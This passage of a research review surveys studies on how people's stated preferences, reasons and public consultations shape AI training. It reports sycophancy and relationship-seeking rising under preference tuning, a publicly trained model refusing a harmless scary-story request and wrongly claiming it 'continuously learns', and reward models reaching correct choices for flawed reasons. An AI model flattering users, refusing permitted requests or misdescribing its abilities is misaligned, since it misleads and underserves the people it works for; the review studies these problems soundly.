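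The gap of three percentage points is modest, and for about a quarter of participants the instructions worked better than the choices. Participants couldn't tell which would work better for them, and picked the more accurate source about half the time when Ellis and Huang let them decide which one the AI should use.

Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain the results from PRISM, because participants' priorities matched the reputations of the models they scored highly, and their requests about length predicted their scores. Similarly, in the experiments on homes and films, people reported fairly accurately how much weight they gave each attribute when researchers named the attributes.

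Poor measurement explains some of the mismatch, though the data don't show how much. The number of figures and capitalised words in an answer had almost no connection with how factual participants thought it was, so a test based on that measure would find nothing even if everyone rewarded exactly what they said they wanted. But the two text features for good writing and several viewpoints did correspond to participants' perceptions, and priorities still didn't detectably predict the credit for either. Reputation scores have the advantage of averaging many people's opinions, which removes much of the noise. The perception-weighted scores fell between the other two measures, and Chen and colleagues couldn't distinguish them statistically from either.

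Context explains another part of the mismatch. Length raised ratings by 1.7 points more in conversations about controversial subjects than in those on freely chosen topics, and refusals lowered them by 1.2 points less. How much one person rewarded length varied about as much between conversations as it did between people. A survey slider can't record that someone wants a long answer about immigration and a short one about a recipe, though an interviewer could ask when length matters.

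People also don't always give the same answer twice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which more than 400 people decided which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw six of the cases repeatedly over three to five sessions and changed their answers between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, more often in difficult cases. In PRISM-X, participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the two methods agreed on the favourite only 69 per cent of the time. This inconsistency limits how well even a perfect account of someone's priorities could predict their choices.

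### Truthfulness and flattery

The conflict between stated and revealed preferences would matter most if people said they wanted the truth but rewarded flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. It also cites evidence that preference data can favour answers that agree with the user, even when those answers are no more truthful. These findings come from separate studies, so they don't show that the people who said they wanted truthfulness also favoured answers that agreed with them.

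In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6 per cent) chose the flattering one. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. They may have been looking for sympathy, and might still want the truth when they ask a factual question.

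Other evidence suggests that this taste for flattery has limits. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) slightly disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the standard version, perhaps because companies have already given users as much flattery as they like. In PRISM-X, each extra point for sycophancy on a ten-point scale went with a preference rating 2.3 points higher out of 100, compared with 4.9 points higher for specific, tailored content.

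### Short answers and untested causes

The weight on length may not apply to the answers people get now. Half of the answers that Chen and colleagues analysed had 57 words or fewer, and all came from models available in 2023. Another 50 words may improve an answer that short but only annoy the reader of one that already fills a page. PRISM-X used newer models, but their opening answers were also short, with averages of about 260 to 360 characters.

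None of these studies varied length on its own, so longer answers may have scored higher because of something else in them. In the later part of each PRISM conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, and greater length was still associated with a score 1.8 points higher. That makes differences between models a less likely explanation, but the longer answer may have contained a better example. The comparison of the three measures and the analysis of written requests also need repeating with new data, because Chen and colleagues added both after writing their analysis plan.

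They propose an experiment that would vary length and other properties separately and have independent judges check qualities such as factual accuracy. Before seeing any answers, participants would state their general priorities and their specific wishes, such as how long an answer should be. If the specific wishes predicted their choices, a developer could ask one direct question to learn what the scores from six conversations did not show.

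## Experiments that add reflection, reasons or personal data to training

Several teams have tested whether models improve when they learn from more than people's choices. They build two models for the same people or requests, give only one of them extra material, and compare the results. That material has included a conversation about what "respectful" means, raters' written reasons, and a learned profile of one person's tastes.

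### A conversation about respect

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a method that builds a reward model for one person out of a conversation. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched short episodes from a simple computer game. Four characters each own an orchard, and a blue one goes around picking apples. Participants judged whether the blue character behaved respectfully. The method works as follows:

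1. A program groups the episodes by similarity and picks the most typical one from each group, so that the person sees varied examples.
2. The person says whether the character was respectful in each episode, and why.
3. A language model (GPT-3.5 in these studies) reads the comments, proposes what the person may be paying attention to, and suggests other features they could consider.
4. The person explains why these features do or don't matter. Anyone who has changed their mind can go back and revise their comments.
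5. The language model estimates how likely the person is to call each of a new set of episodes respectful (p) or disrespectful (q). It asks about the episode with the highest uncertainty, 1 − |p − q|, and the person explains their judgment.
6. The whole conversation becomes the instructions for the language model, which then acts as that person's reward model and labels new episodes.

This resembles an interview in value sensitive design, but nobody has to condense the transcript into rules or categories, because the reward model takes the full transcript as input.

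Blair and colleagues compared the method with a version that left out the discussion. Both versions collected examples with explanations, so the comparison tests the effect of reflection rather than reasons. A second study gave nine people dilemmas in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, harming different people or animals. In both studies, participants labelled 50 cases after the conversation, and the researchers tested the reward models on 20 of them.

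| Reward model | Respectful behaviour | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Explained examples with discussion | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples without discussion | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network, 30 labels from one person | 59% | 79% |
| The same network, 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |
| Image-based network, 30 labels from one person | not tested | 67% |
| Image-based network, 30 labels from every participant | not tested | 77% |

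*Share of a person's labels predicted correctly, from Blair and colleagues. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.*

Discussion raised accuracy by 9 percentage points in the first study and 12 in the second, or about two more correct predictions in every 20. The first gain is fairly secure, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 13 points. The second study had only nine people, and its interval is wider, from 4 to 27 points.

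Ordinary supervised models, which learn only from labels, did worse on respect and better on the dilemmas. Participants had very different ideas of respect. One person considered only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, three others used seven criteria each, and only one pair of participants used the same set. A network trained on everybody's labels could be no more accurate than chance. Participants agreed more on the dilemmas, where eight of the nine considered the number of casualties and eight considered traffic rules. The small network also received a list of 26 facts about each dilemma, so it didn't have to extract the facts that might matter.

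Blair and colleagues emphasise that their method needs few examples (four in the first study and six in the second), but it takes more of a person's time than labelling. The conversation about the dilemmas lasted 18 minutes on average. At the speed participants worked, labelling 30 dilemmas would have taken about seven minutes and produced a better model. In the study of respect, the conversation took 16 minutes and 30 labels would have taken about eight, but the conversation gave the better result. Talking to people seems worth the extra time when they mean different things by the same word.

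The conversation may also have created some of the agreement it was meant to predict. Several participants changed their idea of respect after the language model suggested features they hadn't considered, and they labelled the test episodes only afterwards. If a participant adopted a suggestion, the transcript would predict their labels better than their original comments did. Blair and colleagues regard such changes as people working out what they value. They may be right, but the study can't distinguish that from people adopting the language model's ideas. Asking participants to label the episodes again a few weeks later would show whether the new definitions lasted.

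The researchers didn't use these reward models to train anything. They acknowledge that their participants were a fairly uniform group and that the method still needs testing on chatbots. Not every participant could give reasons, and one judged several difficult dilemmas on "vibes".

### Right choices with the wrong reasons

Most experiments that train on written reasons use far more data, much of it from *HelpSteer3* (2025), a public dataset from Nvidia. More than 7,000 people in over 80 regions wrote comments of 50 to 250 words on chatbot answers to about 40,000 requests. Researchers have used these comments mainly to train *generative reward models*, which write an assessment of two answers before choosing one.

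Developers usually reward such a model when its choice matches the rater's. With only two options, it can often be right by luck or for a poor reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare models' assessments, including its own, with raters' comments. They counted an assessment as flawed if Gemini found too little overlap with what the rater wrote. By this measure, 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed assessment. Some of these assessments may have made sound points that the rater had missed.

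Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give the example of a user who asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters. The rater preferred the second of two answers because the first exceeded the limit, left out the product's name and used hashtags. The rater also noted that the second answer omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the second answer too, but praised its emojis and clear labels and made none of the rater's four points. The larger o3 made three of them.

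To train a reward model on the reasons, the researchers had a language model split each comment into separate points. The reward model lists its own points in order of importance and then makes a choice. Its reward is

R = C × (sum of the precision at each matching point) / (number of points the rater made)

where C is 1 if the choice matches the rater's and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of the list so far that matches something the rater said. Suppose the rater made four points. A list that matches at positions one and three earns (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the same matches come at positions two and four, it earns (1/2 + 2/4) / 4, or 0.25. The formula therefore favours putting the rater's concerns first. The researchers also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but the model then made choices that contradicted its own assessments.

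The researchers changed only the reward, so this is one of the cleanest tests of what reasons add. The average score on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, rose from 76.8 to 82.9 per cent for a smaller reward model and from 80.3 to 84.6 per cent for a larger one. Training on choices alone made the assessments worse. The share of raters' points they contained fell from 25 to 21 per cent, while training with reasons raised it to 37 per cent. One-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it with the other, rose from 18 to 62 per cent of the points with choices alone and almost disappeared with reasons.

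The researchers then used each version of the larger reward model to train a language model. Training with the reward model that included reasons produced a score of 69 per cent for creative writing, compared with 62 per cent for the one without. On difficult general requests the scores were 21 and 19 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Which reasons survive the processing

Other researchers have turned raters' comments into yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer is clear. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether an answer meets a given criterion. They compared it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same requests and answers using choices from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a related dataset. The model with criteria scored 83.6 per cent on RM-Bench and 76.3 per cent on JudgeBench, while the Bradley–Terry model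 scored 78.5 and 68.9 per cent.

Some of this advantage came from how the researchers ran the test. For each part of a benchmark, they told the model which criterion to apply, information the Bradley–Terry model could not use. When they had the model judge everything on accuracy, its scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9. It still beat the Bradley–Terry model, but its lead on JudgeBench shrank from 7 points to 2.

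Both benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model can identify the correct answer. The results show that raters' comments help a model notice errors and failures to follow instructions, but they are only weak evidence about values. Wang, Zeng and colleagues built a benchmark of 487 comparisons that also covers qualities such as clarity, relevance and repetition. On this benchmark, the model with criteria scored 91.6 per cent and the Bradley–Terry model 89.5, a much smaller gap than on the other two.

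The processing also removes many of the comments most likely to express a personal value. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept a criterion only if every other rater of the same answer had mentioned something similar, which reduced 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000. This excludes any reason given by only one rater, whereas one person's objection could become a rule in the STELA focus groups. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* kept points that cited concrete evidence in the answer and dropped general subjective statements. Both procedures would probably have removed a rater's remark that a letter of condolence felt cold.

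Filtering is defensible if the aim is to remove careless or mistaken comments. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues used a looser standard of similarity, they kept nearly three times as many criteria but got slightly lower scores on both benchmarks. However, benchmarks built around correct answers don't measure how well a model understands a minority's point of view, so strict filtering would score better on them even if it discarded something important.

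Cost is another obstacle, since a comment takes much longer to write than a click. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 12,000 comparisons with comments and 48,000 without. They trained a second model on the comments to predict which points a good assessment of any two answers should cover. That model then checks the reward model's assessment and calculates a score,

F = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

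where m is the number of points the assessment covers correctly, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. An assessment that covers three points, misses two and gets one wrong scores 6 / (6 + 2 + 2), or 0.6. A mistake costs more than an omission.

This training improved results on all seven benchmarks Li and colleagues used, compared with training on choices alone. A developer may therefore need written reasons for only a fifth of the data, but the points for the rest are a model's predictions of what people would have said. The method can apply common concerns to a large dataset, but it can't reveal an objection that nobody wrote down.

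### Reasons about other people's secrets

The reasons in HelpSteer3 mostly concern how good an answer is for the person who asked. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the answer can harm someone else. They tested AI agents that search a user's files and send a message on the user's behalf. The agent has to decide what the recipient needs to know, and the message may reveal something about an indirect stakeholder.

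In one of their scenarios, an aid worker asks the agent to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra food, with family sizes and registration numbers. One version of the email contains only the requested information. The other also includes the children's malnutrition measurements and mentions a mother's swollen legs. A rater preferred the shorter email because "it only shares operational data", while the other exposed medical information. Unlike the preference label alone, this reason includes a rule about what a logistics officer should and shouldn't learn.

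Tamber and colleagues collected 3,516 judgments from 599 people, covering 1,350 pairs of messages. Raters marked whether each message leaked something sensitive and whether it left out something the recipient needed. They also chose the better message and explained why. The researchers then trained three small language models with two rewards. One reward came from a language model that read all the human judgments of two earlier messages for the same scenario, including the written reasons, before it compared new messages. The other came from a reward model trained on the raters' choices and leak labels but not their reasons.

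| Language model | Training | Leaks something sensitive | Leaves out something needed | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 63% | 49% | 19% |
| | Choices and leak labels | 35% | 60% | 26% |
| | All judgments, with reasons | 41% | 52% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 75% | 41% | 13% |
| | Choices and leak labels | 47% | 59% | 18% |
| | All judgments, with reasons | 41% | 49% | 28% |
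| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | None | 56% | 53% | 19% |
| | Choices and leak labels | 28% | 62% | 26% |
| | All judgments, with reasons | 29% | 51% | 33% |

*Share of messages in 200 test scenarios, with ordinary instructions, from Tamber and colleagues.*

Both rewards reduced leaks, but models trained without the reasons did so partly by giving less information. Models trained with the reasons more often wrote messages that protected private information and still served their purpose, although the advantage for Qwen3-4B was under two percentage points.

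The two rewards differ in more than the reasons. The researchers left the labels for missing information out of the second reward because they considered them too rare to learn from, which probably helps explain why these models omitted more. The first reward also used human judgments about the scenario it was scoring, while the second applied general lessons from the whole dataset. Tamber and colleagues don't report results for a version of the first reward that received the same judgments without the written reasons, which would show what the reasons contributed.

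Human judgments did make automated marking more consistent. Four leading language models marked messages for leaks, and their average agreement with one another rose from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.71 when they were given the raters' judgments and reasons. This may be only because all four followed the same raters. But on 30 scenarios that the researchers had labelled themselves, the models' average agreement with the researchers also rose, from 0.45 to 0.54, when they were given judgments about the other message in each pair.

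The scenarios are invented, because real ones would expose the people in them, and the raters aren't the families whose health is at stake. A mother in the aid programme might object to the logistics officer having her registration number, or she might not mind sharing the measurements if that brought food sooner. A rater's reasons can draw attention to indirect stakeholders, but the rater is still guessing what those people would want.

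### Tuning a model to one person

Conversations and comments take effort, so a developer would prefer to learn a person's tastes from ratings they have already given. PRISM-X tested this on the people who had supplied the ratings. Kirk and colleagues trained models on the scores that participants had given chatbots in 2023, then had 530 of these people, from 52 countries, compare four models without knowing which was which:

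- The *untuned model* was Meta's Llama 3.1, in a version with 8 billion parameters.
- The *pooled model* was the same model after training on everybody's ratings together.
- The *personal model* had the same training plus ten extra inputs learned from each person's own ratings, which it received along with that person's messages.
- The *prompted model* was an untuned Llama with a written description of the person, consisting either of demographic details alone or of those details plus a summary of the person's stated preferences, conversations and ratings.

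Participants talked to all four models about a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. They picked their favourite opening answer and later scored each conversation out of 100.

| Model | Chosen as best opening answer | Score compared with the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | 0 |
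| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

*From Kirk and colleagues.*

Training on ratings clearly helped, but most of the benefit came from other people's ratings. Adding a person's own ratings raised the score by about 1.5 points out of 100. Kirk and colleagues also asked participants how much they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription, and participants valued the personal model at 10 cents more than the pooled one. This fits the earlier analysis of the PRISM data by Chen and colleagues, in which personal information barely improved predictions. The pooled model may already adapt to people somewhat, since the topics they ask about are a partial guide to what they like.

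The written descriptions did worse than no description, mainly because they led to shorter answers. Their content may have mattered too. Conversations with models that received the full summary averaged 59, roughly the same as the untuned model, while those based on demographic details alone averaged 52. Age, sex and job seem a poor basis for guessing how someone wants to be answered. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used fairly small models and didn't refine the prompts, and that the leading commercial models probably make better use of such descriptions.

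### What a few minutes of approval can measure

Kirk and colleagues had a language model score every conversation for several traits on a ten-point scale. The models trained on ratings scored 0.50 points higher for flattery, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (such as acting as a friend or claiming shared experiences) and 0.46 higher for specific, tailored content.

Participants gave higher scores to conversations with more of each trait. If these associations are causal, the extra flattery added about 1.1 points, the relationship-seeking 0.7 and the specific content 2.2. The tuned models led the other two by about 7 points on average, so flattery and relationship-seeking would explain roughly a quarter of their lead. Much of the improvement seems to come from real help, or at least greater length, but a developer who looked only at the scores couldn't tell these causes apart.

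The timing of the ratings makes this harder to interpret. Participants had to talk to the four models for at least two minutes and then scored them immediately. In that time they could notice a vague or irritating answer, but not discover that the advice was bad or that a friendly chatbot had begun to replace a friend. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that flattery makes people behave less considerately towards others and that repeated use of relationship-seeking chatbots can create emotional attachment, but they didn't measure either effect. Adding another 5,000 people would only measure first impressions more precisely. To detect later effects, the researchers would have to ask the same people again after weeks of use.

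### Being asked and being inferred about

At the end of the experiment, participants rated six ways of personalising a chatbot on usefulness, comfort and how much control they left the user. Methods that rely on what people deliberately tell the system, such as stated preferences or ratings of answers, averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences without asking. Participants objected most to inferences from their psychological characteristics or physical responses. They saw some use in a chatbot learning from their chat history but felt this gave them less control.

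This is a reason to ask people directly even if it doesn't improve predictions. A person who has stated a preference can read, correct or withdraw it. The ten inputs behind a personal model came from ratings, which participants also found acceptable, but neither the user nor the developer can read those inputs to find out what has been inferred about the user. However, the survey measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and people who dislike being profiled may still leave the feature on.

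### Simulated users

Asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models to simulate users when testing personalised models. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of each participant. They gave it the person's demographic details and the person's own descriptions of their ideal chatbot and their values.

In one version, GPT-4o read and ranked the four conversations that the real person had held. It picked that person's favourite 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. In the other version, GPT-4o held its own conversations with the four models, and its success rate fell to 32 per cent. For comparison, participants' own scores and rankings agreed on the favourite 69 per cent of the time.

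The simulated users did much better at predicting which models were popular overall, and their results had a correlation of at least 0.98 with those of real participants. But there were only four models to rank, and the version that read real conversations still reversed the top two. A developer could reasonably use simulated users to reject a clearly worse model. They would be little help in deciding whether the personal model was worth having, because that depended on a small difference and on knowing individuals.

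Some of the errors came from the way GPT-4o read the material. When it held its own conversations, it ranked whichever model came first as the best 45 per cent of the time, and whichever came last only 7 per cent. The researchers had shuffled the order, so each position should have won about 25 per cent of the time. Real participants only slightly preferred the last position.

The simulated users also favoured general policy questions such as universal basic income and remote work, while real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, and recent events that GPT-4o had no information about. The simulated users' messages were polished, agreeable and much alike, especially on emotional wellbeing, where real people varied the most. The simulated users often repeated phrases from their profiles.

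Flattery also developed differently with simulated users. In conversations with real people, a more flattering message from either side tended to be followed by more flattery from the other. When a simulated user became more flattering, the chatbot became less so in its next reply. A developer who relied on simulated users could therefore miss the escalation that makes flattery a concern in long conversations. GPT-4o is an older model, and Kirk and colleagues expect purpose-built simulators to do better. But even a much better simulator would depend on its profile, and participants' profiles from 2023 could not have shown which news story would matter to them two years later.

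## Turning open answers from the public into training targets

A developer can't learn from one person's tastes how a chatbot should treat everybody else. Several teams have therefore asked hundreds or thousands of people how a chatbot should behave, and condensed the answers into a form developers can use to choose which replies a model should learn from. STELA similarly turned people's remarks into rules, but didn't hold a vote or train a model.

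### Voting on statements

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help write a ruleset. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants could add their own after voting on 30. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

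The researchers then deleted duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They deleted "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because no ruleset could give a chatbot of that time the means to do so. Current AI agents can send emails, so people might well disagree about that statement now.

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used Polis's method for sorting participants into groups that tended to vote alike. There were two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement received a score for *group-aware consensus*:

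Score = share of the first group that agreed × share of the second group that agreed

A statement that 80 per cent of each group supports scores 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which would have missed the cut-off of 0.723. The formula protects the smaller group, because a statement that nobody in it supports scores zero however popular it is in the larger one. Passing on a statement lowers its score as much as disagreeing with it does.

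The researchers set the cut-off by counting 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own ruleset and taking the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two lists to be comparable, partly because they hadn't adapted the training procedure. As a result, the length of the company's list determined how much disagreement was enough to exclude a statement. One excluded statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The final ruleset doesn't show that people disagreed about which should come first.

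Three researchers merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't count more because several people had submitted it. They combined one participant's request for "facts, and all possible solutions to questions" with two statements about accuracy, and the merged version left out the request for all possible solutions. They then rephrased each statement as an instruction for comparing answers, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

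The ideas in the resulting 75 principles overlapped by about half with those in Anthropic's 58. The public's list emphasised objectivity and people with disabilities more, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Some principles were too vague to follow, such as the one favouring the response with "the most good qualities".

Participants had no separate place to give reasons, and they voted without seeing examples of a chatbot's answers. Huang and colleagues recommend showing examples in future, since people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it.

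### A model trained on the public's rules

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's ruleset and another on Anthropic's. They kept the rest of the training identical, including the human ratings for helpfulness, so the differences between the models should come from the rulesets.

The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The improvement was relatively large for disability, which Anthropic's ruleset didn't mention. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the two models scored within half a percentage point of each other. Human raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the standard model led by 22 points on the Elo scale, which means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. (The paper's table labels this score "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.)

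The public model also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its more frequent refusals to give an opinion. This result doesn't mean the consultation failed, because someone can hold firm political views and still not want a chatbot to repeat them.

Two of the sample answers show how a short rule can go wrong. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, apparently because one of its rules favours the least scary response. Whoever proposed that rule probably wasn't thinking of people who want a scary story. When a user asked whether the model could learn new things, it said it was "designed to continuously learn and improve". This fits a rule about learning from mistakes, but the standard model denied having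 any such ability. The public's list has several rules about truthfulness, but it doesn't rank its rules, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

Huang and colleagues chose prompts that were likely to bring out differences, so the samples don't show how often these problems occur. They also had no direct measure of whether a model follows its rules, and *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing such rulesets, notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model follows a specific principle. Huang and colleagues do point out that the models differed in the directions the rulesets would suggest. This is reasonable evidence that the ruleset mattered, but weaker evidence that public participation reduced bias, because the public's list also had more principles and more positive wording, and a company could have written a list like that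 itself.

### From an interview to a values card

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that people who vote for the same statement may understand its words differently. One of their examples of a supposedly shared value, "The AI should not give advice", is unfair to the earlier project, since Huang and colleagues list it among the statements that failed for lack of support. But the objection does apply to the phrase "the most good qualities".

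Their alternative, *Moral Graph Elicitation*, defines a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a choice and considers part of living well. Like one of the thick models of value that Edelman and other colleagues later recommended, this definition leaves out anything that serves merely as a means. The method has five steps:

1. The participant picks a hard case and types what ChatGPT should consider when answering it. The cases were a Christian girl thinking about an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and a user asking about the weapons carried by the rioters of January 6.
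2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what the participant pays attention to in similar choices. If the reply is a slogan, the chatbot can ask what good the slogan protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so.
3. GPT-4 drafts a *values card* with a title, a one-sentence instruction and a short list of things to attend to. If an existing card seems to express the same value, the participant sees that one instead. The participant can ask for changes.
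4. GPT-4 writes short stories in which an imaginary person moves from one card's value to another's. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser.
5. If most participants say yes, the program draws an arrow from the first card to the second for that context. The cards and arrows together form the *moral graph*.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it with other concerns.

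The program ranks the cards with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages by the links between them. If participants judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and a third value wiser than curiosity, the first judgment also raises the third value's score. A developer could then find the highest-ranked card for a given moment in a conversation and reward answers that fit it.

### One answer about abortion

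One participant began, "Do what Jesus would want you to do. Don't do it." When the chatbot asked for a personal experience, the participant recalled thinking they were pregnant in college. They said they would have had an abortion then, but their views had changed as their faith matured. They now thought more about other people's feelings and turned to the Bible for guidance.

GPT-4 turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant agreed, but only for Christians, because encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users. The participant still objected, but finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked the participant and submitted the card, but the published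 version doesn't contain the restriction.

In the graph, this card belongs to a branch about religion. Under the top card in that branch, "Faith-anchored personal growth", ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with their faith and the importance of conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present the change as a move from ideology towards a value that more people can share. But the participant first answered that abortion is murder, and neither card includes that claim.

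The interview recorded reasons and circumstances that a vote on Polis would have missed, including how the participant's mind had changed, but most of them are in the transcript and not on the card. The chatbot's assurance is also misleading, because the graph is meant to guide a model that many people use. The participant may have accepted the card partly because of that assurance.

### What participants endorsed

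Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of them ended up with a card. After duplicates were merged, the graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented. The researchers also showed participants their own card between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought its position was fair. An appendix describes this result as people endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim, because participants could think the position was fair and still prefer their own value.

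The researchers also ran two consultations on Polis, each with 300 people. Moral Graph Elicitation got higher ratings than Polis on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. Some of the difference may be due to participants having a chatbot ask about their views for 15 minutes.

The stories are the weakest part of the method, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. In one story, a person who wanted to instil discipline realises that curiosity can be a stronger source of personal growth. A participant who says the person became wiser may have been persuaded by the story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and hope to use real people's accounts instead. They also note that the votes formed a coherent graph with only one small loop, but GPT-4 could have produced that pattern by consistently favouring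 the same values. A simple way to check whether the stories influenced the votes would be to show some participants a story with the change reversed.

Participants were as likely to select a card that came from a different case (38.3 per cent) as one from the case they were considering (38.2 per cent). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards apply to new situations. Another possible explanation is that the cards are so general that they no longer reflect the cases they came from.

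The method gives some weight to experience. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one, and their most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, that card rose in the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, although it is only one card on one question.

Klingefjord and colleagues had not trained a model on the graph when they published these results. The cards give more detailed instructions than the public's ruleset, but the study doesn't show whether a model would follow them or whether people would prefer its answers.

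### Objectives from the public and rules from experts

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) ask the public what a chatbot should achieve and ask experts how to achieve it. They separate the two questions because a rating of a chatbot's reply depends on both what the rater wants and what the rater expects the reply to do. Someone rating a reply to a suicidal user, for example, may want the user to survive but be wrong about which reply makes that more likely.

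The method was tested on three kinds of mental health request: requests for information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. For each kind, about 300 Americans discussed their experiences and described good outcomes, bad outcomes and values that the chatbot should respect. The participants submitted more than 1,000 statements, but only about ten people voted on each, so a program predicted the missing votes. The program then scored each statement by its support in the demographic group that liked it least. GPT-4 condensed the statements with enough support into draft objectives, which seven mental health experts revised.

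Another group of about 300 people voted on the revised objectives. Konya and colleagues kept an objective if more than 75 per cent of all participants and more than 66 per cent of the least supportive group approved. They call these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The experts then worked with GPT-4 to produce nine to 27 rules for each kind of request.

| Kind of request | Objective from the public | Rule from the experts |
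|---|---|---|
| Information | The user understands the issue or diagnosis better | Support the answer with vetted studies or websites |
| Non-urgent problem | The user doesn't get a clinically inaccurate idea of mental health | Never promise that a recommendation will improve symptoms |
| High risk | The user avoids acting on impulse | Don't give unsolicited advice on personal decisions |

*Examples from Konya and colleagues.*

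GPT-4o grades how well an answer follows each rule, from −1 if it breaks the rule to 1 if it follows it. The grades are then combined:

Score = Σ (grade × weight) / Σ weight

A rule's weight is the share of experts who thought it would help achieve an objective, minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over all the objectives. Suppose one rule has a weight of 0.6 and another has 0.2. An answer that follows the first and breaks the second scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.5. A developer could use these scores as training rewards or to block poor answers.

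To test the scores, experts judged how well 65 answers served the objectives. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with their judgments. Given one answer the experts judged good and one they judged bad, the score would rank the good one higher about 96 per cent of the time. The weights hardly mattered, since weighting all the rules equally gave a correlation of 0.83.

This shows that a language model can use the rules to judge answers much as experts would, at least on a small sample, but not that the answers help people in distress, which is what the public asked for. The experts may also be wrong about which answers help. On average, they gave the rules a weight of only 0.35, so they often saw no connection between a given rule and a given objective.

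Public support for the complete sets of objectives was between 96 and 98 per cent, and at least 92 per cent in every demographic group. An earlier process that asked people to approve a policy on mental health got 76 per cent support. Konya and colleagues suspect that support rose because people no longer had to agree on what would work. A simpler explanation is that few people oppose objectives such as helping users understand a diagnosis.

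Predictions and values are also harder to separate than the method assumes. The rule against unsolicited advice on personal decisions relies on a prediction about what will prevent impulsive behaviour, but it also puts a person's independence ahead of a possibly useful warning. Members of the public might weigh those differently from the experts, and they never voted on the rules. Their reasons and experiences help produce the objectives, but the experts decide what to do when two objectives conflict.

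### Rankings and reasons for OpenAI's Model Spec

Companies can also ask the public to judge an existing ruleset. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a consultation about the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each considered between five and 20 difficult requests and ranked four answers to each request. They explained their rankings, in their native language if they wished, and wrote their own marking criteria.

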